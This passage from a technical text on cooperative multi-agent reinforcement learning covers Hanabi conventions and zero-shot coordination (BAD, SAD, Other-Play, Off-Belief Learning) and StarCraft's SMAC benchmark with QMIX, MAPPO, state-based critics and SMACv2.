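The literal content tells Bob nothing about whether his newest card is playable. At the start, only 1s are playable, and they make up 15 of the 50 cards, so the public probability is 0.3. After the hint, Bob knows that his newest card isn't red. Of the 40 cards that aren't red, 12 are 1s, so the probability is still 0.3. (Bob can also see Alice's hand, which would shift his private estimate slightly.)

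But Bob may know how Alice chooses her hints. Suppose that, when Bob's second card is his only red one, Alice hints "red" with probability 0.8 if his newest card is playable and 0.1 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{playable} \mid \text{"red"}) = \frac{0.3 \cdot 0.8}{0.3 \cdot 0.8 + 0.7 \cdot 0.1} \approx 0.77.$$

The probability would be 1 if Alice gave this hint only when the newest card was playable, and would stay at 0.3 if her choice didn't depend on that card. The extra information comes entirely from Alice's policy, so Bob can use it only if he knows that policy.

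This is a convention, an arbitrary agreement about what an action means. "Green" would have worked as well as "red". People also read intent without any prior agreement. In one of Bard and colleagues' examples, a player learns only that a certain card is red but can still guess that it is playable, because there would be little reason to mention it otherwise.

With more players, a single hint can lead to two plays. Suppose the red stack is empty and Alice tells Carol that she has a 2. Bob, who plays before Carol, sees that it is the red 2 and that Carol is likely to play it too early. He infers that Alice gave the hint because he holds the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays that card, which makes Carol's 2 safe to play. Experienced players call this a finesse.

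### The Bayesian Action Decoder

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) builds this kind of inference into a learning algorithm called BAD, which uses the coordinator's prescriptions from the rescue problem. Alice's private information is Bob's hand, so her prescription gives an action for every hand Bob might hold.

Listing prescriptions is out of the question. Bob has about nine million possible hands if the order of the cards counts, and the game has 20 actions, so there could be as many as $20^{9{,}000{,}000}$ prescriptions. BAD generates them with a neural network instead:

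1. Alice and Bob hold the same public belief about the cards in both hands, calculated only from what both have observed.
2. The network takes this belief and any hand Bob might hold, and gives probabilities for Alice's actions. A random seed that both players share turns these probabilities into one definite action for each hand.
3. Alice takes the action for the hand she actually sees.
4. Both players rule out the hands for which the prescription would have chosen a different action.

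If $f$ is a possible hand, $u$ is Alice's action and $\hat\pi$ is the prescription, the last step is

$$P(f \mid u, \hat\pi) \propto \mathbb{1}[\hat\pi(f) = u]\; P(f),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the prescription gives $u$ for that hand and 0 if it doesn't.

The shared seed resolves a conflict between exploring and communicating. An agent has to try unusual actions to learn, but if it picks them at random, its partner can't tell what they mean. In BAD, the players try unusual prescriptions together, and each prescription is deterministic, so Bob always knows which rule Alice is using.

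An exact public belief would also be too large, since there are about $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ possible pairs of hands at the start. BAD instead stores separate probabilities for each card and estimates the update from 3,000 sampled hands in training and 20,000 in the final test. This approximation loses some of the connections between cards. A further correction partly restores them by accounting for the cards likely to be in other positions.

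BAD learned the convention in the example above. When one agent hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card next more than 80% of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the agents' information about their hands came from conventions and the rest from literal hints and counting cards.

### Scores with a familiar partner

These are average self-play scores for two players, with a copy of the agent as its partner:

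| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | hand-written rules | 22.99 |
| FireFlower | hand-written, human-style conventions | 22.56 |
| Rainbow | learning without memory, 100 million steps | 20.64 |
| ACHA | recurrent learning, 20 billion steps | 22.73 |
| BAD | learning with public beliefs | 23.92 |
| SAD | recurrent learning with a training signal | 23.97 |

The first five scores are for the best agent of each kind and count lost games as 0. BAD averages 24.17 if losing teams keep their points. SAD's score is an average over twelve agents. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced SAD as a simpler way to keep exploration from obscuring the meaning of actions. During training, Bob sees both Alice's action and the one she would have taken without exploring. After training, she no longer explores, so he doesn't need the extra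 signal.

Learning can still get stuck. Bard and colleagues ran ACHA 50 times with the same settings in the two-player game, and about a third of the runs stayed below 15 points. They describe an equilibrium in which nobody gives meaningful hints and everybody ignores the hints they receive. As with the rescuers, no player can escape it by changing strategy alone.

With five players, the learning agents did much worse, averaging 16.80 for ACHA and 15.26 for Rainbow, while a hand-written program averaged 24.89. The best hand-written programs for larger teams use a code that depends on everyone seeing every hand except their own. One of them, HatBot, numbers the possible recommendations to a player from 0 to 7. If the recommendations to the other four players are 3, 6, 7 and 2, their sum is 18, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. The player giving the hint signals this 2 by choosing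 which of the four players to hint and whether to name a colour or a rank, which allows eight signals.

Each listener can see the other three listeners' hands and work out their recommendations. The player who should receive 6 adds up the others, gets 12, and finds that only 6 gives the total a remainder of 2. All four listeners learn what to do from one hint, although its literal content concerns only one of them.

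### When the partner comes from another training run

High self-play scores depended on having the right partner. Bard and colleagues took ten ACHA agents that each scored at least 20 in self-play and paired them with one another. Their scores fell sharply, in some cases to almost zero. One agent used colour hints to mean that its partner could discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to show which card to play.

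Suppose Bob has learned the opposite convention from Alice's, so that he expects her to hint "red" with probability 0.1 if his newest card is playable and 0.8 if it isn't. The same hint then lowers his estimate of the probability that the card is playable from 0.3 to about 0.05, and he may throw away a card that Alice wanted him to play. Three mistaken plays lose the game, so even occasional misunderstandings can reduce the score to 0.

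Researchers measure this problem with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a new partner without practicing together first. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that SAD agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) reports 23.97 in self-play and 6.26 in cross-play for its own collection of policies.

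### Other-Play: conventions that survive relabelling

Hu and colleagues illustrate their solution with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the first nine, but two separate runs will usually settle on different ones. Players who choose among the nine at random would average $1/9 \approx 0.11$. The tenth lever is the only one that both players can single out, so they should choose it and get 0.9.

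Other-Play finds such solutions by training an agent with randomly relabelled copies of its own policy. If $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)),$$

where $J$ is the team's expected reward. In Hanabi, swapping colours changes nothing of substance, so there are $5! = 120$ relabellings. In each training game, each agent sees the colours under its own random relabelling. If Alice hints "red" to mean "play your newest card", Bob is equally likely to see any of the five colours. Even if he reads two of them as "play your newest card", he will understand her only 40% of the time. Conventions based on rank aren't affected, so the agents learn those instead.

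| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task of predicting whether the agent's own cards are playable or safe to discard helped more than Other-Play did on its own. Hu and colleagues suggest that this task encourages agents to rely on the literal content of hints.

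They also recruited 20 people from a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These scores include points earned in games where they lost all their lives. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. This is good evidence that it helped these players, but the study tested only one agent of each kind.

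Other-Play gives up any convention that treats one colour differently from another, and someone has to specify which relabellings are harmless. It also allows some arbitrary conventions. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works under any relabelling of the colours but confuses a partner who hasn't learned it. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) prove that Other-Play doesn't reliably choose between equally good but incompatible solutions. They add a tie-breaking rule that solves the formal problem, but conclude that the formal problem then fails to capture the aim of zero-shot coordination, which is supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

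### Off-Belief Learning: start from what hints literally mean

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, instead control how agents interpret each other's past actions. An agent learns a policy $\pi_1$ on the assumption that all past actions came from a fixed policy $\pi_0$ and that all future ones will come from $\pi_1$. The value of a history $h_i$ is

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P(\cdot \mid h_i, \pi_0)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\big],$$

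where $\tau$ is a possible full history of the game, including what $h_i$ leaves out.

At the first level, $\pi_0$ picks actions at random. A random player's choices reveal nothing about what it sees, so a hint conveys only its literal content. When Alice hints "red", Bob's estimate for his newest card stays at 0.3. The agents can still communicate because they assume sensible future behaviour when planning. Alice can hint "1" instead, knowing that Bob will recognise the card as a 1 and play it.

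A small game shows why the past and the future need different assumptions. Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob can guess which it is. A correct guess earns the team 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to guess earns 0.5. Alice can switch on a lamp at no penalty, remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1.

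Agents trained by self-play use the lamp as a code and score 10, but in cross-play about half the pairs disagree about the code and lose 10. An agent that expects its partner to act randomly later ends the game for 1, since Bob would probably waste the information. With Off-Belief Learning, Alice knows that Bob would infer nothing from the lamp, so he would decline to guess and the team would score 0.5. But Bob will act on what he sees himself, so Alice removes the barrier and the team scores 5, no matter who trained Bob.

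The method can then be repeated. At level 2, agents interpret past actions as those of a level-1 player, who tends to share useful facts, and each later level builds on the one before it in the same way. In theory, each level defines a unique policy, so separate runs should end up with the same conventions. In Hanabi, a second network estimates the agent's own hand on the assumption that its partner has been following the previous level's policy. The algorithm samples a hand from these estimates, simulates the agent's action and its partner's reply, and learns from the result.

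| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With an imitation of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 shows how far agents can get without conventions, and the later levels recover almost all of the remaining three points. The last column shows how each agent scores when paired with a network trained to copy human games. That network may account for part of the remaining gap, because it scores only 17.46 in three-player games when paired with itself.

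Off-Belief Learning doesn't need a list of symmetries, but it has other limitations. Agents need to start from an equivalent $\pi_0$ and use compatible numbers of levels, and each level requires more training. The guarantee of a unique policy covers only turn-based games. A designer can put simultaneous moves in an artificial order, but the order may change the result. The agents also don't adapt to their partner during a game, which people often do. Adding levels doesn't help with every partner, and the average score with one Other-Play agent that relied on rank hints fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4.

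### Unfamiliar partners and language models

A high cross-play score between runs of the same program may not show that an agent can play well with other partners. The self-play agent in the 2020 human study averaged 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed, but 9.15 with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tests how well zero-shot methods perform when implementation details change.

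*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides more realistic partners that stand in for human players in two- and three-player games. They were trained on more than 100,000 human games and then improved with reinforcement learning. Researchers can test agents against them only through an online service and must register their experiments beforehand, which makes it harder to tune an agent to these partners.

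Some newer training methods extend earlier ideas. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) applies Other-Play to a different class of symmetries, based on expected reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) trains a main agent with a population of partners. Hu and colleagues tried this approach in 2020 but did not get good cross-play in Hanabi. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) gives a reinforcement learning agent a text description of the game, and agents from separate runs score about as well with each other as with copies of themselves.

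Language models without such training did much worse in that work. BERT and DistilBERT, two small models fine-tuned on Hanabi games, averaged about 10 points over 1,200 games. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports the same average, with a best game of 23, and an average of about 4.5 for a version of GPT-2 that generated its moves as text. GPT-2 was better at predicting moves in the test data, so imitating individual moves well didn't guarantee good play. These models were old by 2025, and their scores are a poor guide to what current language models can do.

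*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tests newer language models in three prompt settings, pairs different models with each other, and separately checks how well they keep track of the game. That check is useful because a model that reads only a transcript has to reconstruct what it has learned from hints, which the standard observation supplies, so a low score could come from forgetting a hint or from misreading its intent.

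Even a perfect score may not show that agents can coordinate with strangers. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) examines a miniature version of Hanabi in which a single best joint policy scores 10, so agents that each find it will agree. The researchers therefore changed the rewards to create two equally good but incompatible conventions and a safe option with a lower reward. Agents then choose between a risky code and a safe action, a choice similar to the one in the lamp game.

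## StarCraft battles: training with information the agents will not have

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which armies fight on a large map and each unit sees only the ground near it. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned small battles from the game into SMAC, a test for cooperating agents. A separate agent controls each unit, and all agents on the team share one reward, so a battle is a Dec-POMDP. The game's built-in program controls the enemy. DeepMind's AlphaStar, by contrast, played the full game with a single controller for all its units.

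### What a unit sees

The first release had 22 maps, named after the armies in them. In 3s5z, three Stalkers and five Zealots fight an identical army, and in 5m_vs_6m, five Marines face six. The team wins if it kills every enemy within a time limit. By default, it also earns reward during the battle for damage and kills.

WhiRL's *SMAC*, the benchmark's software, includes a short example program. At each step, the program gets one observation per agent, a separate global state, and a list of each agent's legal actions. It then picks a legal action for every agent, and the environment returns a single reward.

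An agent sees units up to a distance of 9 and can shoot up to a distance of 6. For each ally or enemy in sight, it observes the distance, the relative position, the health, the shield and the type of unit. It can also observe the last actions of visible allies, and the terrain at eight points around it. The environment divides every number by its maximum. For example, a Marine at position (10, 10) might face four enemies:

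| Enemy | Position | Distance | Relative x | Relative y | Health | In shooting range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unhurt | (14, 13) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1 | yes |
| 2, wounded | (18, 10) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.4 | no |
| 3, unhurt | (20, 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 4, dead | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The third enemy is just out of sight, so its entries are the same as a dead unit's. The same is true of allies out of sight. An agent with memory can sometimes tell the difference. If a unit that was close by a moment ago disappears, it must have died, because it can't have walked out of sight in one step. Enemies can also be out of every agent's sight, so the agents' pooled observations don't always reveal the world state, and a battle isn't necessarily a Dec-MDP.

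In the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning toolkit, action 0 does nothing, action 1 stops the unit, actions 2 to 5 move it in one of four directions, and each action from 6 upwards attacks a particular enemy. An agent has six actions plus one per enemy, which gives 70 on the map with 64 enemies. The list of legal actions, called the action mask, allows an attack only if the enemy is in shooting range. Action 0 is the only action available to dead units, and living units can't choose it.

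The mask is itself an observation, because even without any other input it indicates whether the agent is alive and which enemies the agent can shoot.

The global state contains the positions, health and types of all units, how soon each allied unit can attack again, and every agent's last action. It leaves out how soon the enemies can attack, so it isn't quite the full world state, and it doesn't record what each agent has seen so far. SMAC's rules let a learning algorithm use this state during training, but during testing each agent must act on its own history alone.

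This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution. It suits problems where agents train in a simulator, which can expose the full state, but must then act without that information. QMIX and MAPPO are widely used methods of this kind.

### QMIX: one joint value made from many

QMIX is a form of Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to and chooses the action with the highest estimate. For a team, Q-learning would naturally estimate the value of each joint action, but on 5m_vs_6m, five agents with 12 actions each have $12^5 = 248{,}832$ joint actions, and no agent could find the best one from its own observations.

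Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how QMIX splits the estimate between two kinds of network:

1. Each agent has a recurrent network that receives its current observation and its last action. It gives a value $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ for each action the agent could take. If the agents share one network, it also receives the agent's number.
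2. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into a joint value $Q_{tot}$. Further networks, called hypernetworks, read the global state and set the mixing network's weights.

Training adjusts all these networks together to reduce the squared error

$$\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{tot}(h', a', s') - Q_{tot}(h, a, s)\Big)^2,$$

where $h$ is the joint history, $s$ is the global state, and primes mark the next step. After training, the mixing network and the hypernetworks are no longer needed. Each agent keeps its own network and takes the legal action with the highest $Q_i$.

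This works only if the agents' separate choices add up to the best joint action. QMIX ensures this by requiring that the joint value never falls when one agent's value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

If every agent picks the action with its highest $Q_i$, no other combination of actions can then give a higher $Q_{tot}$. On 5m_vs_6m, finding the maximum requires checking 60 values instead of 248,832. The mixing network meets the requirement because the hypernetworks take the absolute value of every weight they produce, so no weight is negative. The global state goes into the hypernetworks rather than directly into the mixing network because the joint value may rise or fall with features of the state.

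An earlier method, value decomposition networks, simply adds the agents' values. That also makes the separate choices consistent, but it can represent far fewer joint values. Rashid and colleagues give a one-step example in which each agent chooses A or B:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 1 | 8 |

If all four pairs are equally common in the data, the best approximation by a sum gives them values of −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. QMIX can represent the table exactly. Each agent can give A a value of 0 and B a value of 1, and the mixing network can turn totals of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 8.

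### What QMIX cannot represent

The requirement rules out any joint value for which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. The rescuers show when this happens. Suppose the victim is on the left:

| | Rescuer 2 goes left | Rescuer 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuer 1 goes left | 10 | $p$ |
| Rescuer 1 goes right | $p$ | −10 |

If the penalty $p$ for splitting up is −2, rescuer 1 should go left whatever rescuer 2 does. If it is −20 and rescuer 2 goes right, rescuer 1 does better to go right too, even though both will find an empty room. No mixing network with non-negative weights can represent the second case. Rashid and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Mahajan and colleagues that this restriction can stop QMIX from learning an optimal policy, and that more random exploration makes the problem worse.

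Partial observability adds another problem, even when the penalty is only −2. Suppose the victim is on the left but rescuer 2's signal indicates "right". Rescuer 2's network can use only the signal, so it should give "right" the higher value. The global state shows that the joint value is higher if rescuer 2 goes left, but the mixing network can't reverse rescuer 2's preference and can at most give it a weight of zero. QMIX therefore can't always represent the true joint value in a Dec-POMDP, though its approximation may still be good enough to produce the right actions.

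QMIX did much better than the alternatives in Samvelyan and colleagues' first tests. They compared it with independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns its own values and treats the others as part of the environment, and with COMA, in which a central network judges the agents' actions. These are median win rates over 12 runs of 10 million steps:

| Map | QMIX | Independent Q-learning | COMA |
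|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| 2s3z | 100% | 39% | 66% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 81% | 4% | 0% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 58% | 20% | 0% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| corridor | 0% | 0% | 0% |

COMA also uses the global state in training, so access to it doesn't guarantee good results. WhiRL warns that performance can change between versions of StarCraft II, so these scores may not be comparable with those from other papers.

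Samvelyan and colleagues also replaced QMIX's recurrent agent networks with ones that have no memory. Memory turned out to be essential on only some maps. When seven Zealots fought 32 exploding Banelings, the final median win rate was 100% with or without memory. Removing memory lowered the rate from 100% to 85% when three Stalkers fought three Zealots, and from 100% to 10% when two Stalkers fought a Spine Crawler, a stationary defensive structure.

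### MAPPO: a critic that sees the battlefield

MAPPO is the multi-agent version of PPO, one of the general policy gradient methods in the Stratego comparison. It trains a policy network, which maps an agent's own observations to probabilities for its actions, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward the team can still expect. The critic receives the global state and is used only in training.

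The critic's purpose is to judge actions. If the state changes from $s$ to $s'$ and the team earns $r$, the simplest estimate of how much better the action was than expected is

$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

This is called the advantage. Like other policy gradient methods, MAPPO favours actions with a positive advantage. To prevent a few lucky results from changing the policy too much, it optimises

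$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" limits this ratio to the given range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, a good action with a probability of 0.5 brings no further gain in the objective once its probability has reached 0.6. The version without a central critic, IPPO, gives each agent a critic that uses only that agent's own history.

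| Network | What it receives | Needed after training |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX agent network | own observation, last action, memory of earlier steps | yes |
| QMIX mixing network | the agents' values, with weights set from the global state | no |
| MAPPO policy network | own observations | yes |
| MAPPO critic | global state | no |

### Why the state alone can mislead the critic

Seeing the true state does not always help a critic, because the future reward depends on what the agents will do, which depends on their histories. Two agents in the same world state may have very different information about it.

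For example, suppose a treasure is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. In the first step, an agent can look, which gives a reward of −1 and shows it where the treasure is, or wait, which gives a reward of 0 and no information. In the second step, it opens a door and receives a reward of 10 if the treasure is there and −10 if not. The agent currently looks half the time. It opens the correct door after looking and a random door after waiting. Rewards are not discounted.

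If the treasure is on the left, the agent can have either of two histories at the second step:

| History | World state | Expected reward from here |
|---|---|---|
| looked and saw "left" | treasure left | 10 |
| waited | treasure left | 0 |

A critic that receives only the state can't distinguish these rows, so it learns their average, 5. The same happens when the treasure is on the right. With this critic, looking in the first step appears to be worth $-1 + 5 = 4$ and waiting $0 + 5 = 5$, but looking is actually worth 9 and waiting 0.

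Training on these estimates makes the agent look less often. As it does, the critic's value for the second step falls equally for both actions, so waiting always appears better by 1. Eventually the agent never looks, and it earns 0 on average instead of 9. The critic has learned its average correctly, but looking changes only what the agent knows, which the state doesn't include.

Baisero and Amato (2021) analysed this problem for a single agent in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. They showed that when a policy depends on the history, the value of a state alone is generally not well defined. In the example, "treasure left" is worth 4.5 in the first step and 5 on average in the second, and both numbers change with how often the agent has looked. They also showed that a state value can be biased even when it is well defined.

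Their correction is to give the critic the history as well as the state. The value of a history is then the average over the states that it leaves possible:

$$V(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, V(h, s).$$

In the example, this critic gives 10 after looking and 0 after waiting, so it correctly favours looking. The state adds nothing to $V(h)$ in principle, but it can make the critic easier to train because the network doesn't have to infer the state from the history.

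Lyu and colleagues (2022) extended the analysis to teams in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They found that critics based only on the state can bias the policy updates and, even without bias, can make them noisier. This is a serious objection to the usual argument for centralised training, but it applies less in some settings. If each state gives every agent a fixed observation and the policies are reactive, the state determines how everyone will act, so its value is well defined and correct. A learner can also avoid the bias by judging each action by all the reward that follows it and using the critic only as a baseline to subtract, but this makes the estimates noisier.

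Agents in SMAC have little reason to gather information, so a state-based critic probably does less harm there than in the treasure problem. QMIX is also less prone to this problem, because its joint value depends on the agents' histories through their individual values.

### Using the state to learn beliefs

Another option is to use the state before reinforcement learning begins. Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, train a separate model for each agent to predict the state from that agent's history:

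1. The agents act at random for a while, and the environment records their histories together with the true states.
2. A recurrent network summarises each history. A second network, the encoder, compresses the information about the true state that the history leaves out into a hidden variable $z$. A third, the decoder, reconstructs the state from the history and $z$.
3. After this training, the encoder is no longer needed. The agent draws several values of $z$ at random, and the decoder turns each into a prediction of the state. The average of these predictions serves as the agent's belief.
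4. Each agent then learns to act from its current observation and its belief, without access to the state or to the other agents' observations.

The training objective for the second step is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid s, h_i)}\big[\log p(s \mid h_i, z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid s, h_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder for making $z$ differ too much from the random values the agent must use later, when it doesn't know the state.

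The agents therefore need the state only for a limited amount of early data, and reinforcement learning itself is decentralised. Pritz and Leung report that separating the two tasks made learning faster and improved the final results. They tested the method on small grid worlds, including one much like the treasure problem. In that world, three corners hold treasures, only one of which is worth anything, and an "oracle" in the fourth corner shows which treasure is valuable for one step.

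The method assumes that the environment is deterministic. Training the belief model on random behaviour is another weakness. In the corridor with the lamp, what agent 1 should conclude when agent 2 disappears depends on agent 2's policy. A model trained while agent 2 moved at random would still treat its movements as random after agent 2 had learned to react to the lamp. Off-Belief Learning makes that assumption deliberately, but here it could make the beliefs less accurate.

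### Playing without looking

By 2022, the best algorithms won nearly every battle on most SMAC maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) examined how much these battles tested the agents' ability to use their observations. They trained open-loop policies, which receive only the time step and the agent's identity, and compared them with policies given the usual observations.

Such policies can succeed because every SMAC battle on a given map starts with the same units in the same places. Suppose the transitions are also deterministic, so that $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. A deterministic joint policy then produces the same sequence of states and actions every time. Each agent can memorise its own actions and replay them without seeing anything, and the team will get the same score. The best open-loop policy is therefore as good as the best policy that sees the whole state. The agents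 still have to discover a good sequence, but the observation function does not affect the best score they can achieve.

Ellis and colleagues found that open-loop MAPPO matched ordinary MAPPO on several maps, including 2s3z, 3s5z and one with 24 units on each side. It did clearly worse on 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m but still won often. It learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, where two Colossi face 64 Zerglings, but open-loop QMIX did well there. The only maps where neither method found a good open-loop policy were 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z and corridor.

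These policies weren't completely blind, because Ellis and colleagues left the action mask in place. Suppose a policy attacks enemy 3 whenever the mask allows it and otherwise moves east. Its unit will walk east until enemy 3 is in range, then start shooting. The mask makes the unit's behaviour depend on where the enemy is, even though the policy receives no observation. The test shows that agents can win many battles without the normal observations, but not that a fixed sequence of actions would always be enough.

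In a second test, Ellis and colleagues trained a network to predict the joint values of finished QMIX agents with some or all of the features hidden. With every feature except the time step hidden, the typical error was 5% of the average value on 27m_vs_30m, 8% on corridor and 21% on 5m_vs_6m. Even with no features hidden, the error on 5m_vs_6m was 14%.

The result for corridor shows why this test is weaker evidence than the first. The time step predicted the joint value rather well on that map, yet neither open-loop method learned to win there. If trained agents usually win in about the same way, it is easy to predict how well they will be doing after 20 steps, but an agent may still need observations to choose its actions.

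Fixed starts also make it hard to tell whether agents have learned anything general. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration* (2023) tested trained QMIX agents from starting positions they hadn't seen in training and found their policies brittle. Policies with access to the global state were less brittle.

### When hidden information is meaningful

Random starts would force agents to look around, but wouldn't necessarily make them depend on one another. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" if one agent observes something that

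- matters for another agent's current or future actions,
- is unknown to that other agent, and
- can't be inferred from what the other agent observes.

The lamp in the corridor meets all three conditions when agent 1 is on the left. In the version without a lamp, the hidden right-hand cell fails the third condition because each agent can work out who is there. Anything that no agent can ever observe doesn't count either, since no agent could use it or pass it on.

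In SMAC, the agents can see further than they can shoot, so a unit always sees any enemy it could attack. The two armies also start close together, so the enemy is easy to find. Most of what an agent needs to know is therefore already in its own observation. Ellis and colleagues conclude that SMAC is partially observable, but not in a very meaningful way. The next section describes a 2026 audit of the same question on StarCraft-like maps.

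### SMACv2: random armies and random starts

Ellis and colleagues' replacement, SMACv2, makes three changes:

- **Teams.** At the start of each battle, the environment draws every unit at random from three types. Both sides get the same units, except that the enemy has extra ones on some maps.
- **Starting positions.** The allies either start at random places on one side, with the enemies in mirrored positions on the other, or start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals.
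- **Ranges.** Each type of unit has its own sight and attack ranges from the original game instead of the fixed 9 and 6. The minimum attack range is 2, because units that fight at close quarters would otherwise find it too hard to attack.

An agent can no longer know in advance what kind of unit it will control or where it will be. Each of the game's three races has five army sizes: 5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11 and 20 against 23.

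Ellis and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on each map, for 10 million steps each time. The open-loop policy didn't learn to play well on any map, even though SMACv2 still supplies the action mask. QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles against armies of equal size and very few against larger ones, especially when 20 units faced 23. QMIX did clearly better than MAPPO on two maps and about as well on the others, though MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped. Hiding all features from the value predictor increased its error by at least 12% of the average value on the SMACv2 maps they tested, compared with at most 7% in SMAC.

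MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so giving the critic the global state brought little benefit. This fits the warning about state-based critics but doesn't confirm it, because the state might also have helped little if each agent could already see most of what mattered.

### Only the first agent to spot an enemy sees it

Random starts and teams don't by themselves make partial observability meaningful, so Ellis and colleagues added a harder version, the extended partial observability challenge. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it normally for the rest of the battle. The environment makes a random draw for every other agent. With probability $p$, that agent can also see the enemy when it comes into range; otherwise the enemy stays invisible to that agent for the rest of the battle, even at close range.

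With $p = 0$, an enemy is visible to only one agent. The team must concentrate its fire on targets that most of its members can't see. The agents have no message channel, so the agent that sees an enemy must signal through its actions, like the first controller in Witsenhausen's problem. For instance, if an agent can observe its allies' last actions, it can see which enemy they are attacking and join in.

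The action mask would reveal much of this information, since it shows an agent which enemies are in range even if they are invisible. Ellis and colleagues found little difference between $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ with the mask in place, so they removed it, and an attack on an out-of-range enemy now does nothing. They also gave the team six units against five, because in even battles the agents struggled too much with the basics for the choice of target to matter.

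With these changes, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps when $p = 1$, but struggled to win even a modest share of battles when $p = 0$. Results for $p = 0.5$ were similar to those for $p = 0$. The drop shows that the hidden information matters for these algorithms' performance. Nobody knows how much of the drop a better algorithm could recover, because nobody has calculated the best possible win rate when only one agent can see each enemy.

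## Particle worlds and an audit of 37 tasks: does the hidden information matter?

A StarCraft battle involves so many units, ranges and health values that tracing a result to one missing observation is hard. The particle environments are much simpler. The agents are discs that move on a plane among fixed landmarks, and in some tasks they can send each other symbols. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) adapted an earlier world of this kind into a set of tasks that researchers still use.

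### Three tasks and what each agent sees

In PettingZoo's *Simple Speaker Listener*, one of three coloured landmarks is the goal. Only the speaker knows which one, and only the listener can move. At each of 25 steps, the speaker sends one of three symbols, and the team loses reward equal to the squared distance between the listener and the goal.

In PettingZoo's *Simple Reference*, both agents move and send symbols, choosing from a set of ten. Each agent has a goal that only the other agent knows. In PettingZoo's *Simple Spread*, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding, and they can't send messages.

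| Task | Agent | What it observes | Entries | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener | speaker | colour of the goal | 3 | everything else |
| Speaker Listener | listener | own velocity, landmarks, latest symbol | 11 | the goal |
| Reference | each | own velocity, landmarks, partner's goal, partner's latest symbol | 21 | own goal, partner's position and velocity |
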